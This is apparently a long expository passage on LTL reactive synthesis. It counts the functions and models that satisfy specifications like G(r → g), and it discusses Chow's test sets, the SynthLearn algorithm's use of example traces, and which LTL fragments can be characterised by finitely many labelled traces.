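G(r → F g) now also excludes some functions. It allows the 26 that grant every request at once, as well as machines that sometimes grant one step late. Such a machine withholds the grant in one state, then moves to the other state, which grants on every input. If A withholds, its output and transition at idle steps are free, as are both transitions out of B, which gives 16 functions. If B withholds, there are four choices for B at idle steps and three for the transitions out of A, which gives 12. So 26 + 16 + 12 = 54 functions realise the formula.

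| Information given | Functions up to T = 3 | Functions of two-state machines |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16,384 | 148 |
| the trace | 2,048 | 21 |
| G(r → F g) | 16,384 | 54 |
| G(r → g) | 128 | 26 |
| G(r → g) and the trace | 64 | 13 |
| G(r ↔ g) | 1 | 1 |

A bound on memory has two advantages over a horizon. The count covers infinite behaviour, so liveness requirements affect it. Short traces are also enough to tell the candidates apart, because if two-state machines compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input sequence of at most three steps. Each of the 148 functions therefore corresponds to a different one of the 16,384 labellings.

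The bound is a strong assumption, since it excludes more than 99% of the labellings before the designer has given any information about the system. Suppose she wants a system that grants every request and also grants from the third consecutive idle step onwards. That function realises G(r → g) and fits the trace, but it needs three states to distinguish zero, one, and two or more preceding idle steps. The count of 13 therefore leaves it out, and the designer can't tell this from the count. Raising the bound to three states would include it, but there are 46,656 tables with three states and about 17 million with four.

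Finkbeiner and Klein describe bounded synthesis as raising the bound step by step until a solution exists. For G(r → g), it would stop at one state. Copying and always granting are both one-state solutions, so looking for the smallest machine doesn't decide between them. The trace rules out always granting, which leaves copying as the only one-state solution. The other 12 functions also fit the formula and the trace, and are excluded only because they need a second state.

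### Counting models instead of functions

Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, remark that an LTL formula has either zero or infinitely many models, where a model is a transition system, meaning a machine with particular states and transitions. Finkbeiner and Torfah explain why in *Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*. Once a formula has one model, unrolling a loop in it produces a larger transition system with the same behaviour, and one can repeat this forever. So G(r ↔ g) has infinitely many models, but its count of functions is still one because they all compute the copying function. Likewise, 28 of the 256 two-state tables compute each one-state function.

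To get finite numbers, Torfah and Zimmermann bound the size of the models. They distinguish two kinds.

A word-model of length k is a lasso that satisfies the formula, written as a prefix u and a repeating part v with k letters in total. Over r and g there are 32 such pairs for k = 2. Of these, 24 satisfy G(r → F g), 18 satisfy G(r → g) and 8 satisfy G(r ↔ g). The last formula has 8 word-models but only one realisation, so counting word-models doesn't measure the designer's remaining choice. Most of them differ in what the environment does. The count is more useful in model checking, where one can count the runs of a system that violate a requirement. It also overstates the number of distinct traces, because it includes every description of a lasso separately. For k = 2, repeating {g} forever counts twice, once with an empty prefix and once with a prefix of one letter.

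A tree-model of height k is a finite tree in which each edge represents an input and each node carries an output. At each leaf, every input leads back to a node on the branch from the root to that leaf, so the system can run forever. Every infinite path must satisfy the formula. A tree-model can represent an implementation because it branches on every input and so specifies a response to everything the environment might do.

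Different tree-models can represent the same function, though. Outputs sit on the nodes, as in a Moore machine, so G(r → g) has only one realisation, which always grants. Yet the formula has 16 tree-models of height one, because each of the two leaves has two return edges, and each edge can go to the root or back to the leaf itself.

Some functions have no tree-model. Consider the formula ¬g ∧ G(X g ↔ (g ∨ ¬r)), which forbids a grant at the first step and requires a grant at every step after the first one without a request. On the branch where every step has a request, no node has a grant. If the first step without a request comes at the leaf of this branch, the system must move to a node with a grant, but the leaf only leads back to nodes on its own branch. The formula therefore has no tree-models of any height, although a Moore machine with two states realises it.

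In an extended version of the paper, Torfah and Zimmermann add graph-models, which are arbitrary transition systems with k reachable states. Every finite-state implementation is a graph-model for some k, but several graph-models can still compute the same function.

### How hard the counting is

The complexity results use counting classes, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. His class #P ("sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, when a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Formally, these problems count the sequences of guesses that lead a guessing-and-checking machine to accept. The larger classes give that machine polynomial memory (#PSPACE), exponential time (#EXPTIME), exponential memory (#EXPSPACE) or doubly exponential time (#2EXPTIME). A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently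 with the count unchanged, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

The results depend on how one writes the bound k. A bound of one million takes a million symbols in unary but 20 in binary, so with binary the models can be exponentially larger than the input.

| Objects to count | k in unary | k in binary |
|---|---|---|
| word-models of length k | #P-complete | #PSPACE-complete |
| tree-models of height k | #EXPTIME-complete | #EXPSPACE-hard, in #2EXPTIME |
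| graph-models with k states | #P-hard, in #P with a PSPACE oracle | #EXPTIME-complete |

An oracle here is a subroutine that answers any question solvable in polynomial memory, at no cost in time.

Counting word-models with a unary bound is in #P because a machine can guess a lasso and check it in polynomial time. It is #P-hard because the case k = 1 includes counting the satisfying assignments of a propositional formula. A #P function can grow at most exponentially with the length of its input, but the number of labelled trees grows doubly exponentially with their height, as the count up to horizon T did. Counting tree-models therefore needs larger classes, and its exact complexity with a binary bound is open. These counting problems remain hard for safety formulas, since the hardness proofs use only those.

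These are worst-case results, and the proofs don't provide practical algorithms. Finkbeiner and Torfah had earlier published algorithms for safety formulas that take time linear in k. They work backwards from the last letter of a word or the leaves of a tree, combining numbers instead of listing models. For G(r → g) and a plain horizon, the number of ways to label n levels is cₙ = 2cₙ₋₁², because a step without a request allows two outputs and a step with a request allows one. Starting from c₀ = 1, this gives 2, 8 and 128. The full algorithm also handles the return edges. It guesses which conditions hold where a loop begins, checks the guess as it works backwards, and ensures that each model corresponds to exactly one successful run.

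Counting time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for word-models and triply exponentially for tree-models. Finkbeiner and Torfah consider this acceptable because specifications are typically small and implementations large. That is plausible for formulas like the arbiter's, but not for nearly complete specifications, where knowing the number of remaining functions would be most useful. The properties for Bosch's signal processors, described earlier, were about as long as the circuit code.

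Translating the problem into propositional logic and using an existing counter instead can require too many variables. Finkbeiner and Torfah estimate that a tree of depth 5 with three input bits needs about 100,000 propositional variables, when the counters of the time could handle between 1,000 and 10,000.

### Measured counts and newer tools

Finkbeiner and Torfah report no measured counts, but Niederländer (2015) does in *Approximate LTL Model Counting*, a bachelor's thesis from the same university. For ten-step traces over ten propositions, without loops, her exact counter gave 0.097% as the share satisfying G a and 99.9% as the share satisfying F a. Both figures are right, since a is true at all ten steps in one trace out of 1,024 and false at all ten in the same proportion. But the same table gives 6.67% for a U b, where a similar calculation gives two thirds, so a digit is probably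 missing. An estimate from a million random traces put G a at 0.0074%, which is too far from the exact value to be due to chance.

Her results for trees show how much such percentages depend on conventions. For two propositions and the smallest trees, she gives 29.62% for G a and 81.48% for F a. These equal 8/27 and 22/27, the correct shares for three-node trees if every node must have at least one true proposition. If nodes could have none, the shares would be 12.5% and 62.5%.

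Later work has mostly counted traces. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) uses an approximate counter to guide the repair of specifications that no system can realise. Its evaluation compares how the approximate and exact counters rank 500 random formulas, using lassos of 6 to 10 states. Torfah's *Model Counting for Reactive Systems* (2019) gives algorithms for counting infinite traces, lassos and finite prefixes that settle a property, but leaves counting implementations to future work.

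The propositional counters that translations of LTL rely on are still improving. Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, present the exact counter Ganak2 and describe scalability as still a fundamental challenge. Yang and Meel (2025), in *Rounding meets approximate model counting*, report that ApproxMC6 solves 204 more of 1,890 benchmark problems than its predecessor ApproxMC and runs four times as fast. In Niederländer's experiments, an earlier version of ApproxMC had produced no result after five days on traces of length 20. Faster counters should help with traces, but they don't help much with functions, because each further step of the horizon roughly doubles the number of labels with one binary input and roughly quadruples it with two.

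### Does the number matter?

Torfah and Zimmermann recommend counting implementations to measure how much choice a specification leaves and how much a new requirement would reduce it. But the raw count can be misleading, because the remaining functions may differ only in ways that don't matter to the designer. This could well be true for G(r → g). If the designer declares, as Bormann's method allows, that grants matter only at steps with a request, then all 128 functions are equally good.

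We can still count the functions if we treat those that agree wherever the designer cares as one. If she minds unrequested grants only at the first step, perhaps because the resource is still starting up, the 128 functions fall into two groups, depending on what they do when the first step is idle. But she has to say what she cares about, and she may not think of it until she sees an example.

Some of these differences would matter to most designers. The arbiter formula, for example, allows the round-robin machine, machines that grant only on request, and even one that keeps a client waiting for a million steps each time.

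A specification that leaves only a few functions can still be seriously ambiguous. G(g ↔ X g) leaves only four, but one of them always grants and another never does. Far more functions satisfy G(r → g), though they all grant every request. A designer therefore needs to know how bad the worst alternative would be as well as how many alternatives there are.

The number of fitting functions is more informative for comparing additions to the same specification. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of free labels in the running example. The trace fixes three labels on its own but only one more when G(r → g) is already known, so most of what it records is redundant. The 64 remaining functions leave six labels free, so narrowing them to one takes at least six yes-or-no answers.

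Percentages are less useful than counts. From T = 3 to T = 4, the share of functions that G(r → g) excludes rises from 99.2% to 99.997%, but the number of functions left also rises, from 128 to 32,768.

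## How far do example traces narrow the choice of function?

A finite set of example traces fixes only finitely many of the infinitely many labels in the tree of input histories, so traces can't determine a single function unless something else limits the candidates. A bound on the number of states is one such limit. A formula is another, though it usually leaves infinitely many functions.

### Traces alone

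In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs to a finite-state machine and watch its outputs, but can't look inside. He proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have produced the same outputs but would behave differently later.

In the running example, one machine has a single state and copies r to g. Another has n + 1 states. It copies r to g for the first n steps, counting as it goes, and from then on grants exactly when there is no request. The two machines agree on every input sequence of up to n steps and disagree at step n + 1, so an experimenter who doesn't know n never knows when she can stop testing.

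The second machine needs its extra states to count, so a bound on the number of states also limits how long an input sequence must be to reveal a difference. If two machines with a and b states compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input sequence of at most a + b − 1 steps. The proof treats the two as one machine with a + b states and groups the states that respond alike to every one-step input sequence, then to every two-step sequence, and so on. Each extra step can only split groups, and once a step splits none, no later step does. The first step leaves at least two groups, because otherwise all states would always respond alike. There can't be more than a + b groups, so the splitting is over by step a + b − 1. For the pair above, the limit is 1 + (n + 1) − 1 = n + 1, which is the step where they first differ.

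If a designer knows that some machine with at most m states computes her intended function, she can identify that function by giving its outputs for every input sequence of length 2m − 1. With one binary input, that means 8 traces for m = 2 but 524,288 for m = 10.

### A smaller set of traces

Much smaller sets of traces are enough if the designer already has a candidate machine and only wants to test whether it is the right one. M. P. Vasilevskii proved bounds on the length of such tests in 1973 but gave no efficient way to construct them. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gave a construction.

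Chow's tester has a design that may contain errors and an informal description of what the software should do. She has no second program to compare the design with, so she works out the right response to each test by hand. A designer who writes example traces for a function nobody has implemented yet is in much the same position. Chow remarks that working out the responses may also reveal ambiguities and gaps in the informal description.

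The construction assumes that the design is minimal, meaning that no two of its states respond alike to all inputs. Let s be its number of states, and let m ≥ s be the tester's estimate of the most states the correct version could have. She then builds the tests as follows:

1. Grow a tree from the initial state, with one branch for each input. Stop at any node whose state the tree has already expanded. The paths from the root, including the empty one, form a set P, which reaches every state and then tries every input there.
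2. Find a set W of input sequences that tells the design's states apart. For any two states, some sequence in W must produce different outputs.
3. Follow each path in P with every possible sequence of 0, 1, 2, … up to m − s further inputs, and follow each of those with every sequence in W.

If the correct version has at most m states and the design gives the right outputs on all these tests, the design computes the right function.

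Take the two-state machine from the first section that grants one step after each request. Call its start state A and the state it enters after a request B. A never grants and B always does, so a single idle step tells them apart and W needs only the sequence 0. P consists of the empty path and the paths 0; 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1. With m = 2, and leaving out tests that are the beginning of longer ones, three traces remain:

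| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

We can check that no other function of a two-state machine fits. The first steps show that the start state, A, doesn't grant on either input. In the second trace, the idle step after the request gets a grant, so the request must have led to a different state, B. The second steps of the last two traces show that B grants on both inputs. The final step of each trace shows where the remaining transitions lead. There is no grant after input 0 or after inputs 1, 0, so the machine is in A in both cases. There is a grant after inputs 1, 1, so it is in B. The traces label only seven of the 14 histories of up to three steps, but with the two-state bound they leave only one of the 148 functions counted in the previous section.

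Those final steps are essential. The single trace with inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 and outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 uses all four transitions but doesn't show where the last one leads. A machine that grants at every step after its first request produces the same trace. More generally, Chow notes that "branch covers", test sets that use every transition at least once, detect every wrong output but can miss a transition to the wrong state.

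The tests become more numerous as the tester allows for more states. For the same machine:

| Bound m | Traces in Chow's set | All sequences of length 2m − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 32 |
| 5 | 24 | 512 |
| 10 | 768 | 524,288 |

Each extra state doubles the number of traces here, and in general multiplies it by roughly the number of input letters. No choice of tests avoids exponential growth, because the correct version might work like a combination lock. Such a machine has m states and copies r to g, except for one output each time the last m inputs match a secret code. It uses its states to track how much of the code it has seen, and starts again after an input that doesn't fit the code. With one binary input there are 2ᵐ possible codes. To confirm the copying function against all these machines, the traces must contain every code, so they need at least 2ᵐ steps in total,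 which is over a million for m = 20.

The practical difficulty is choosing m. Chow leaves it to human judgement, usually based on the design. In his worked example, a program that prints the comments found in a text, he assumes that the correct version has no more states than the four-state design. With three input symbols, P then contains 13 sequences and W contains two, which gives 26 tests of at most five symbols each. He reports applying the method by hand to three larger designs, in computer graphics, process control and telephone switching. If m is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the tests may not reveal this.

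### Traces together with a formula

A formula can occasionally take the place of the bound. For example, two one-step traces, one with a request and one without, are enough to choose among the four functions that realise G(g ↔ X g).

A finite set of example traces doesn't single out one function for the arbiter. A machine can reproduce any finite set of traces that some arbiter produces, and then alternate between its two clients forever, whatever they request. It can also start alternating one step later, or two, and each delay gives a different function that satisfies the formula. An algorithm given the formula and the traces therefore still has to choose among these functions.

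SynthLearn, the algorithm in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, selects a machine on the assumption that the system should treat different histories alike wherever possible. Its inputs are an LTL formula and a finite set of example traces, each the beginning of a longer run. It reports failure if no machine both realises the formula and produces the traces. Otherwise, it builds a partial machine from the examples and then fills in the missing transitions.

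For the arbiter, the examples are these two traces:

- {}, {r₁, g₁}, {r₂, g₂}
- {r₁, r₂, g₁}, {g₂}

In the first trace, neither client requests a grant and neither gets one, then each client requests in turn and gets a grant immediately. In the second, both clients request at the same time, and client 1 gets the first grant and client 2 the next. The first step of the first trace is enough to rule out the round-robin machine, which always gives a grant to some client.

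#### Merging states

SynthLearn arranges the traces as a tree with one node for each prefix of a trace. The arbiter's tree has six nodes, with one root for the start, three nodes for the steps of the first trace, and two for the steps of the second. The algorithm then goes through the nodes from the shortest prefix to the longest and tries to merge each with an earlier one.

Merging two nodes means deciding that the system will respond to future inputs in the same way after both histories. If both nodes have a transition for the same input, the algorithm must also merge the nodes those transitions lead to. If the outputs on any two such transitions conflict, the merge is impossible. RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), a standard algorithm for learning automata from examples, merges nodes in the same way. SynthLearn also checks whether the partial machine after the merge can still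 be completed into one that realises the formula. When the formula permits everything, this check never fails, and the first phase is a version of RPNI.

In the arbiter's tree, the node after the idle step merges with the root, so an idle step at the start leaves the machine in its initial state. The node after the double request stays separate, because merging it with the root would create a loop on which both clients request and client 1 gets the grant. If both kept requesting, the machine would follow this loop forever and never serve client 2, which the formula forbids. The examples also happen to rule out this merge, because an idle step at the root gets no grant, while an idle step after the double request gets g₂. If the second trace stopped after its first step, only the formula would prevent the merge.

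The other three nodes all merge with the root. This leaves two states and five transitions, one for each step of the examples:

| State | no request | r₁ only | r₂ only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody waiting | no grant, stay | g₁, stay | g₂, stay | g₁, go to "client 2 waiting" |
| client 2 waiting | g₂, go to "nobody waiting" | missing | missing | missing |

#### Filling in the missing transitions

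For each missing entry, the second phase lists every combination of output and next state, existing or new, that leaves the formula realisable. SynthLearn prefers existing states, which also guarantees that it finishes, because it could otherwise keep adding new states forever.

Sometimes the machine needs a new state. Suppose client 2 is waiting and client 1 makes a request. If the machine grants g₂ and moves to either existing state, client 1 may never get a grant, because idle steps from there lead to "nobody waiting", where further idle steps produce no grants. If it grants g₁ and stays in the same state, client 1 can keep making requests and prevent client 2 from ever getting a grant. The natural solution is to grant g₂ and enter a third state, "client 1 waiting", which works like the second state with the clients' roles swapped.

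According to the paper, the finished machine is simple and natural. The alternative without examples was to add formulas. With three extra conditions against unrequested grants, suggested on the website of the synthesis tool Strix, Strix returns a machine with nine states. The two traces supply five of the twelve table entries in a three-state arbiter, and the formula and the preference for existing states have to supply the other seven.

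### What the completeness theorem guarantees

The paper proves that, for safety specifications, users can steer the algorithm to any machine that realises the specification. For every minimal Mealy machine M that does so, there is a finite set E of traces of M, of size polynomial in the size of M, from which the algorithm returns M. The algorithm also returns M from any finite set of M's traces that contains E. This holds whatever rule the algorithm uses to choose among possible merges and completions.

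E is a characteristic sample for this algorithm, as defined in the first section, but it doesn't identify M among all functions that fit. The three traces in the table for the delayed-grant machine are such a sample. A machine that grants one step late for the first fifty steps and without delay from then on produces the same three traces, and both machines realise G(r → F g). Another algorithm could return the second machine and still be consistent with the traces and the specification. SynthLearn returns the first because none of the traces forces it to distinguish more than two states.

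The sample described in the proof contains at most t + s² traces for a machine with s states and t transitions. Some traces each end with a different transition. Others lead to the two states of each pair and continue with inputs on which the two respond differently. This sample is slightly too small. For the delayed-grant machine, it consists of the input sequences 0; 1, 0; and 1, 1. As with the branch cover above, these traces don't show where the last transitions lead, so the algorithm could merge the node after 1, 0 with B instead of A. Chow's set for m = s fixes this because it follows every transition with the sequences in W. It needs at most (t + 1)(s − 1) traces, which is still polynomial, so the theorem still holds.

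SynthLearn converts liveness formulas into safety conditions with a limit k. For G(r → F g), k limits how many steps a request may wait. SynthLearn tries k = 0, 1, 2, … and stops at the first limit for which it finds a machine. If the intended machine sometimes makes a client wait five steps, the examples must rule out all smaller limits, for instance by including such a wait. Otherwise SynthLearn may return a faster machine.

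A designer can hardly use the theorem as a method for choosing examples. To write down a characteristic sample, she needs a route to every state of the intended machine and inputs that tell its states apart, and if she knows all this, she practically has the machine already. As the paper notes, the proof also doesn't rely on any particular specification, so it calls for the same number of examples whether the formula is nearly complete or rules nothing out. In practice the formula clearly helps, as the arbiter's two traces show, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much.

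### Why not write the examples as formulas?

LTL can express example traces directly. The arbiter's second trace becomes

(r₁ ∧ r₂ → g₁ ∧ ¬g₂) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ X(¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₂) → X(¬g₁ ∧ g₂))

One could add this to the arbiter formula and run an ordinary synthesis tool. But without a G in front, the added formula constrains only the first two steps. The tool can satisfy it by building a machine that uses a few special states for those steps and then returns to the round-robin pattern. According to *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, this approach often produces more complex machines that don't generalise the decisions in the examples.

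Adding a G in front of the example makes it unrealisable together with the arbiter formula. G(r₁ ∧ r₂ → g₁ ∧ ¬g₂) gives client 1 priority at every double request, so client 2 never gets a grant if both clients ask at every step. The designer meant the example to apply only when nobody is already waiting, but no signal represents that condition. SynthLearn makes this distinction without a signal for it, when it fails to merge the two states.

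### The cost of using examples

In the worst case, SynthLearn takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and polynomial in the total length of the examples. Ordinary LTL synthesis, the special case with no examples, is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm for synthesis from both a formula and examples can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Completing a partial machine can still be harder than building one from scratch. When the specification is a deterministic automaton that the system must drive into a goal state, ordinary synthesis takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a given partial machine has a completion is EXPTIME-hard, even if the partial machine has only two states. This is because different histories can lead to the same state of the partial machine, and the system then needs one continuation that meets whatever the specification still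 requires after each of them.

The implementation reduces this computation by reusing a result from the tool Acacia-Bonzai. When the tool solves the ordinary synthesis problem, it computes a description of all situations from which the system can still succeed. With this description, each test of a merge or completion takes time polynomial in the sizes of the description and the partial machine. The description can be exponentially large, but according to the paper it tends to be compact in practice.

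### Small experiments

The experiments cover four small controllers besides the basic arbiter. For the elevator, the researchers report that they ran the tool on the formula alone, looked for behaviour they didn't like, wrote traces that corrected it, and ran the tool again. They also judged the final machines themselves, so the results show what a few examples can do when experts choose them, but not how well other designers would choose theirs.

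The elevator serves two floors. Its formula requires it to answer every call eventually and not to move with the doors open, among other conditions. Without examples, the tool returned a four-state machine that sometimes moved unnecessarily, such as by going back to floor 0 after serving floor 1 when nobody had called. The researchers then added three traces. In the first, the elevator stays at floor 1 after serving it; in the second, it stays at floor 0 when nobody calls; and in the third, it answers a call from floor 0 without unnecessary delay. With these traces, the tool took 3.10 seconds to produce a machine that moves only when required. It had turned the end of the first trace into a loop, so the elevator waits at floor 1 until someone calls it to floor 0.

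Two variants of the arbiter followed the same pattern. One has a third client whose requests must be granted immediately. For this variant, Strix returned a machine that ignored the two ordinary clients' requests, while SynthLearn, given examples, returned one that records which of them requested first. The other variant forbids grants at two consecutive steps. Its examples all begin with client 1 requesting and receiving a grant, then continue in five different ways to show which client should get the next grant.

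The fourth controller runs the brakes and motor of an electric bike. Its formula forbids charging a full battery but doesn't require charging an empty one. Both Strix and SynthLearn returned a one-state machine that realises the formula and never charges the battery. The researchers corrected this with two scenarios. In the first, the cyclist brakes while the battery isn't full, and the motor brake recharges it. In the second, she brakes with a full battery, and the controller uses the rim brake. They left some inputs unspecified, so the first scenario stands for eight complete traces and the second for two. The new machine recharges the battery during braking whenever the formula allows it.

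## Can labelled traces identify the formula behind them?

Without some limit on the candidate formulas, a finite set of traces rarely leaves only one, and a similar problem arises when identifying a function from traces. Whether a formula has a finite characterising set depends on which other formulas count as candidates and on what kinds of traces the designer may use. In this section, finite traces are completed runs.

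Among the formulas built from r and g with X and ∧, the positive trace {g}, {g} and the negative traces {}, {g} and {g}, {} characterise g ∧ X g, as mentioned in the first section. Every formula in this class is a conjunction of claims that some proposition is true at some step. In the positive trace, only two such claims are true, a grant at the first step and a grant at the second, so a formula consistent with the traces can't contain any others. It must contain the first claim, because otherwise it would be true of {}, {g}, and the second, because otherwise it would be true of {g}, {}. The formula is therefore g ∧ X g.

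Here the positive trace excludes infinitely many additional claims at once. If the class also allows ∨, a formula can contain claims that are false of the positive trace, as (g ∧ X g) ∨ r does, and the negative traces have to exclude them.

### Rivals that finite traces can't exclude

Even with negative traces, a finite set of labelled traces can't always identify the formula, even when that formula is just g. Suppose the class contains everything built from g with X and ∨, and take any finite set of finite traces labelled correctly for g. Let n be the length of the longest trace. No trace has a step n steps after its first, so Xⁿ g is false on all of them, and g ∨ Xⁿ g agrees with g on every trace in the set. The two formulas aren't equivalent, because a trace of n empty steps followed by {g} makes g ∨ Xⁿ g true and g false. Adding that trace to the set would exclude this rival, but not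 the ones with a larger n.

A different family of rivals causes trouble for F(r ∧ g), which requires a request and a grant in the same step at some point. Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, compare it with chains of the form

F(r ∧ F(g ∧ F(r ∧ F(g ∧ …))))

F can be satisfied at the present step, so a single step with both r and g satisfies every link of a chain. Every chain is therefore true of all positive traces for F(r ∧ g). In a negative trace, no step has both r and g, so consecutive links need different steps, and a chain with more links than the trace has steps is false. So for any finite set of traces labelled by F(r ∧ g), a chain with more links than the longest trace has steps fits every label. That chain isn't equivalent to F(r ∧ g), because it is also true of a long enough alternation of {r} and {g},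 where F(r ∧ g) is false.

In full LTL, no formula has a finite characterising set. Given a formula φ and a finite set of traces, choose any trace w outside the set. Let δ be an LTL formula that specifies what is true and false at each step of w and that the last step has no successor, so that only w satisfies δ. If φ is false of w, then φ ∨ δ fits the labels as well as φ does, and if φ is true of w, then φ ∧ ¬δ does. The argument also works for infinite traces if w is a lasso, since an LTL formula can specify how a lasso begins and that it repeats after a certain number of steps.

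Bounding the length of the formula removes the difficulty, much as bounding the number of states did for functions. Fortin and colleagues show this for chain-shaped formulas built with X and F, which exclude conjunctions of separate temporal requirements such as F r ∧ F g. If the designer's formula is known to have at most n symbols, three traces characterise F(r ∧ g). One positive trace is the single step {r, g}, and the other is {} followed by {r, g}. The negative trace repeats {r}, {g} n times. Any chain of at most n symbols that is true of both positive traces is also true of the negative one, unless it is equivalent to F(r ∧ g).

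Fortin and colleagues also determine which chain-shaped formulas have a finite characterising set without such a bound. After some simplification of the formula, the only obstacle is a conjunction such as r ∧ g that the formula reaches with F and doesn't connect to a neighbouring step with X. F(r ∧ X(r ∧ g)) avoids it, because the conjunction must come directly after another request. Four traces characterise this formula:

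- positive: {r}, {r, g}
- positive: {}, {r}, {r, g}
- negative: {}, {}, {r, g}
- negative: {}, {r}, {r}, {g}, {r, g}

### Six fragments with finite characterising sets

Ten Cate and colleagues classify fragments of LTL by their operators rather than by the shape of their formulas. A fragment contains all formulas built from the propositions with a given set of operators, and they ask in which fragments every formula has a finite characterising set relative to the fragment. They consider the temporal operators U, F, X and strict "eventually", together with ∧, ∨, ¬ and the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false). Strict "eventually", written F⁺ φ, requires φ at some later step and abbreviates X F φ.

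Their classification theorem concerns finite traces over at least two propositions. A fragment with at least one temporal operator passes if and only if its operators all belong to one of these six sets:

| Operators | Example | Why finite sets exist |
|---|---|---|
| F⁺, X, ∧, ⊤ | r ∧ F⁺(g ∧ X r) | one trace limits how deeply operators can nest |
| F, ∨, ⊤, ⊥ | r ∨ F g | r and g give only 10 different formulas |
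| F, ¬, ⊤, ⊥ | ¬F ¬g | r and g give only 18 different formulas |
| F, F⁺, X, ⊤ | X X F g | one trace limits how deeply operators can nest |
| X, ¬ | X ¬X g | each formula concerns one proposition at one step |
| F⁺, ¬ | ¬F⁺ ¬g | each formula simplifies to one repeated operator and at most one proposition |

The most expressive of these fragments is built from F⁺, X, ∧ and ⊤, and its proof goes back to Fortin and colleagues. Suppose the target nests temporal operators n deep, and consider a trace of n + 1 steps in which every proposition is always true. Each X or F⁺ moves at least one step forward, so a formula of this fragment is true of the trace exactly if it nests temporal operators at most n deep. Labelling the trace positive therefore excludes all deeper formulas. Only finitely many inequivalent formulas remain, and each one other than the target can be excluded by adding one labelled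 trace on which it differs from the target.

Three traces are enough to identify F⁺(r ∧ g): the positive traces {}, {r, g} and {}, {}, {r, g}, and the negative trace {}, {r}, {g}. The long chains that were a problem for F(r ∧ g) are not a problem here, because each F⁺ moves at least one step forward. For example, F⁺(r ∧ F⁺ g) is false on the first positive trace.

The proof fails for almost any extension of this fragment. With ∨, a formula can have a deeply nested part and still be true of the short trace. With ⊥, the target may be ⊥, which has no positive traces. No finite set of negative traces separates it from every Xⁿ g. Fortin and colleagues stated their result for a fragment that includes ⊥, but ten Cate and colleagues point out that the proof works only without it.

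The classification rules out most of LTL. No fragment that passes has both ∧ and ∨, so any fragment with all the Boolean connectives and a temporal operator fails. None of the six passing fragments can express G(r → g), G(r → F g) or G(r ↔ g).

Every fragment with U also fails, except when U is the only operator and there are exactly two propositions. That fragment passes because it contains only four formulas up to equivalence, namely r, g, r U g and g U r. Adding a third proposition e, say for an error, makes it fail. The proof in ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, compares the target (r U g) U e with the rivals r U (g U (r U (g U … e))). As printed, the proof doesn't work, because the trace {r}, {e} makes the target false and all the rivals true. Changing the target to (r U g) U (r U e) repairs it. This formula allows any number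 of switches between r and g before e, whereas each rival allows only a limited number. A rival that allows more switches than the longest trace can contain has the same truth value as the target on every trace in the set.

Restricting how operators nest can limit the size of characterising sets for formulas with U. Fortin and colleagues study chains of the form ρ₀ ∧ (λ₁ U (ρ₁ ∧ (λ₂ U …))), where each ρ is a conjunction of propositions and each λ is either such a conjunction or ⊥. Their U is strict, so λ₁ need not hold at the present step, only at those between it and the step where the rest of the chain holds. The chains exclude formulas such as (r U g) U (r U e), where one U appears on the left of another. For a fixed finite set of propositions, every chain has a characterising set of at most exponential size. Polynomial size is enough if no λ other than ⊥ contains or is contained in the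 ρ that follows it. Whether it is enough for all the chains is an open question.

### Infinite traces

A single infinite trace can exclude infinitely many rival formulas. The lasso that repeats {r}, {g} forever satisfies every chain of alternating r and g but not F(r ∧ g). Labelling it negative therefore excludes every chain, which no finite set of finite traces could do.

If the class contains all formulas built from r and g with F, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥, three infinite traces characterise F(r ∧ g):

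- positive: {}, {r, g}, then {} forever
- negative: {r}, {g}, repeated forever
- negative: {g}, {r}, repeated forever

Ten Cate and colleagues list only the first of the two negative traces. A class that allows ∨ needs the second as well, because g ∨ F(r ∧ g) is also false of the first and true of the positive trace.

Formulas built from X, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥ also become identifiable when traces are infinite. For the target g, a negative trace in which no proposition is true at the first step and all are true afterwards excludes every g ∨ Xⁿ g with n ≥ 1. The same approach works for any target in this fragment. If the target nests X k deep, its truth depends only on the first k + 1 steps. The example set contains every possible beginning of that length twice, once followed by empty steps forever and once by steps in which every proposition is true.

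This is enough because any other formula of the fragment that fits the labels agrees with the target on every infinite trace. Without negation, making more propositions true can never make a formula false. If the target is true of a trace, it is also true of the version that continues with empty steps. The other formula is then true of that version, and hence of the original trace. If the target is false of the trace, the same argument with the version in which everything is true from step n + 2 shows that the other formula is false too.

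But F and ∧ still fail over infinite traces once there are three propositions. The counterexample is

F(r ∧ g ∧ F(e ∧ F(r ∧ g)))

which requires an immediately granted request, an error in the same step or later, and another immediately granted request in the same step as the error or later. The rivals replace the first r ∧ g with a chain of k alternations between r and g. A negative trace can't contain both infinitely many immediate grants and infinitely many errors, because the required pattern would then occur. So from some step on, it lacks one or the other. A rival can therefore be true only if its whole chain fits before that step, and for large enough k it doesn't. With finitely many traces, some k is large enough for all of them.

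### Traces that continue after infinity

A single negative trace could exclude all these rivals only if it alternated between r and g forever and then contained an error and an immediate grant. A trace indexed by ordinals can do this, but an ordinary infinite trace cannot, because it has no positions after an infinite stretch.

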